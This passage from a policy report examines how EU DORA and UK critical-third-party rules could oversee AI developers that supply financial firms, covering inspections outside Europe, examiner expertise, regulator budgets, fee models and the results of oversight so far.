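The EU has a further difficulty, because each national authority decides for its own banks. If the French authority suspended its banks' use of a service and the German one did not, the supplier might see little reason to change. The lead overseer can try to align the authorities only through opinions that are neither binding nor public.

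### Companies and staff outside Europe

The people who train a model often work outside the jurisdiction of the authority that wants to question them. Google DeepMind is based in London, outside an EU overseer's territory, and Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco.

DORA lets the overseer inspect premises outside the EU that are used to serve EU financial firms, but only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority, once notified, does not object. Inspectors can then enter buildings, copy records and interview people who agree to talk, but they cannot seal files or summon anyone. If the overseer cannot inspect, it must work from the facts it has, and it can take its inability to inspect into account in its recommendations. A company that refused consent might therefore receive a tougher recommendation, which it could also decline to follow. These limits help explain the doubts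 that Clancy and Pielichata reported about control over American cloud providers.

The overseer does have leverage over the supplier's European business. It can require information by formal decision and penalise the designated company for an incomplete answer, even if the missing documents are in California. Under Article 31, a supplier from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation, or financial firms must stop using it. If the ESAs designated Anthropic's American parent, they would have a local company to deal with, though its staff might not be able to explain how Claude worked.

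UK regulators could question DeepMind about a faulty new version of Gemini, but their directions bind only the designated company, Google Cloud EMEA Limited. They would have to order that company to restore the old version, which might achieve little if it had no control over the model.

The Treasury can avoid some of this by designating a different company. In November it named two American ones, Bloomberg L.P. and BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. Designating an AI developer's American company would put the duties on the company that makes the decisions. British regulators would still need help from American courts or authorities if that company refused to cooperate and had few assets in the UK.

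Authorities therefore depend on one another. The FCA says the memorandum between the UK regulators and the ESAs covers incident response as well as everyday oversight. This cooperation could help in the Gemini example, because British regulators can question DeepMind more easily and the ESAs can threaten a daily penalty. Bloomberg, which is on both lists, has an interest in the authorities working together, and its European director told Wraight that "a coherent global approach will be key".

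Cooperation with the United States matters more because most large AI developers are there. Under DORA, the ESAs must make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities, but these create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states. An American agency that disliked European oversight of American companies could object to an inspection, and the overseer could not override the objection.

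### Who would examine a model

Legal powers are of limited use to inspectors who don't know what to ask. For example, an inspector with cloud experience can judge a recovery plan but may not notice that a developer tested a new model only on English-language payments.

DORA requires the joint examination team for each supplier to have expertise in ICT and operational risk. The team's members come from the ESAs and national authorities. The overseers can also consult independent experts in financial stability, digital resilience and ICT security. These requirements don't mention AI, and there is little public evidence on whether the teams include AI experts.

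The UK's FCA announced in October 2026 that it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that would use AI to automate more of its supervision and spot problems at firms sooner (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). This may give its staff useful experience of AI agents, but using a model to read banks' reports is very different from examining how a developer built one. The same month, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) called a deeper understanding of AI risks "critical" to safe adoption.

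The regulators' budgets are small compared with the revenues of the companies they oversee. The FCA (2026) needs £788.9 million for 2026/27, and the PRA's *CP7/26* (2026) proposed a budget of £329.3 million. Together they would have about £1.1 billion ($1.5 billion) to regulate all of British finance. A company with annual sales of $400 billion takes in that much in about 32 hours.

The regulators do not need to match the companies' spending, because they only have to check the developer's work. The quickest way to get the expertise would be to have some specialists from the UK's AI Security Institute join an examination of a model service. Bank supervisors would need to tell them which failures would matter to a payment system.

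### Who pays for oversight

In the EU, designated suppliers pay the full cost of their oversight through fees proportional to their turnover. The UK has not yet decided how to charge suppliers. The three regulators opened a discussion on 24 November 2026 that closes on 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The discussion is part of an FCA consultation on fees for 2027/28 and covers the charging principles, the tariff base (the measure that determines each supplier's share), the fee model and the calculation method. The article gives no estimate of the total cost.

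The choice of tariff base could matter a lot to smaller suppliers. Suppose overseeing the nine designated companies cost £9 million a year, and together they earned £3 billion from systemic services.

| Supplier's income from systemic services | Equal shares | Shares by income |
|---|---|---|
| £1.5 billion | £1 million | £4.5 million |
| £30 million | £1 million | £90,000 |

Equal shares would take more than 3% of the smaller company's income from these services, and less than 0.1% of the larger one's. A charge based on income would be fairer, but harder to apply to an integrated provider that sold hosting and a model together for one price. Google would have an incentive to attribute more of that price to whichever service the regulators did not treat as systemic.

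The regulators have also asked for income data from companies that think they are likely to be designated. An AI developer that replied would give them an early measure of how much financial firms spend on its services. A developer that expected designation might still reply because it wanted to influence the fees.

Huertas and Schmidt warn that suppliers may try to pass oversight costs on to banks and other financial firms, and advise those firms to check the pricing clauses in their contracts. Charging suppliers first is still sensible, because the regulators' budget can then grow as they designate more companies, including any AI developers.

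### What oversight has achieved so far

As of early December 2026, neither regime's regulators seem to have published examination findings, or a recommendation or direction to a supplier. There also appears to be no public record of a DORA penalty, a UK censure or a ban. No supplier appears to have said publicly that it changed a service because of the new oversight.

Both regimes are still new. The EU list is just over a year old, and the UK regulators have overseen their first suppliers for less than five months. XBRL International's *ESAS unveil guide to DORA oversight for critical tech providers* (2025) describes an EU process that starts with designation, continues with annual risk assessments and in-depth examinations, and ends with recommendations and follow-up. A full cycle could easily take more than a year.

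Much of the work is also confidential. The EU overseer sends its recommendations to the supplier and to the authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. It normally has to publish a notice only when a supplier fails to respond, gives an inadequate explanation or incurs a penalty. The absence of notices could mean that suppliers are cooperating, or that the overseers have not yet asked for anything difficult. In the UK, a regulator must give a supplier written notice of a direction, but the chapter on critical third parties does not require it to tell the public.

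The visible work is mostly preparation: the lists, the memorandum between the UK and EU authorities, and the ESAs' questions to some suppliers about frontier AI. The UK regulators have said they will work with suppliers on system-wide risks, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Cooperation may well produce results sooner than sanctions. Denis Beau doubts that the EU's powers could make the largest technology companies act, but this is untested because no supplier is known to have refused a recommendation.

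Some evidence may come from the oversight report that the ESAs must send each year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It would be most useful if it gave the number of recommendations, how many suppliers accepted them and what changed afterwards. If a supplier cut its recovery time in a drill from six hours to two after a recommendation, that would be much better evidence than a year without a major outage, which might be luck. The ESAs could publish such results without naming the supplier or revealing a weakness it had not yet fixed.
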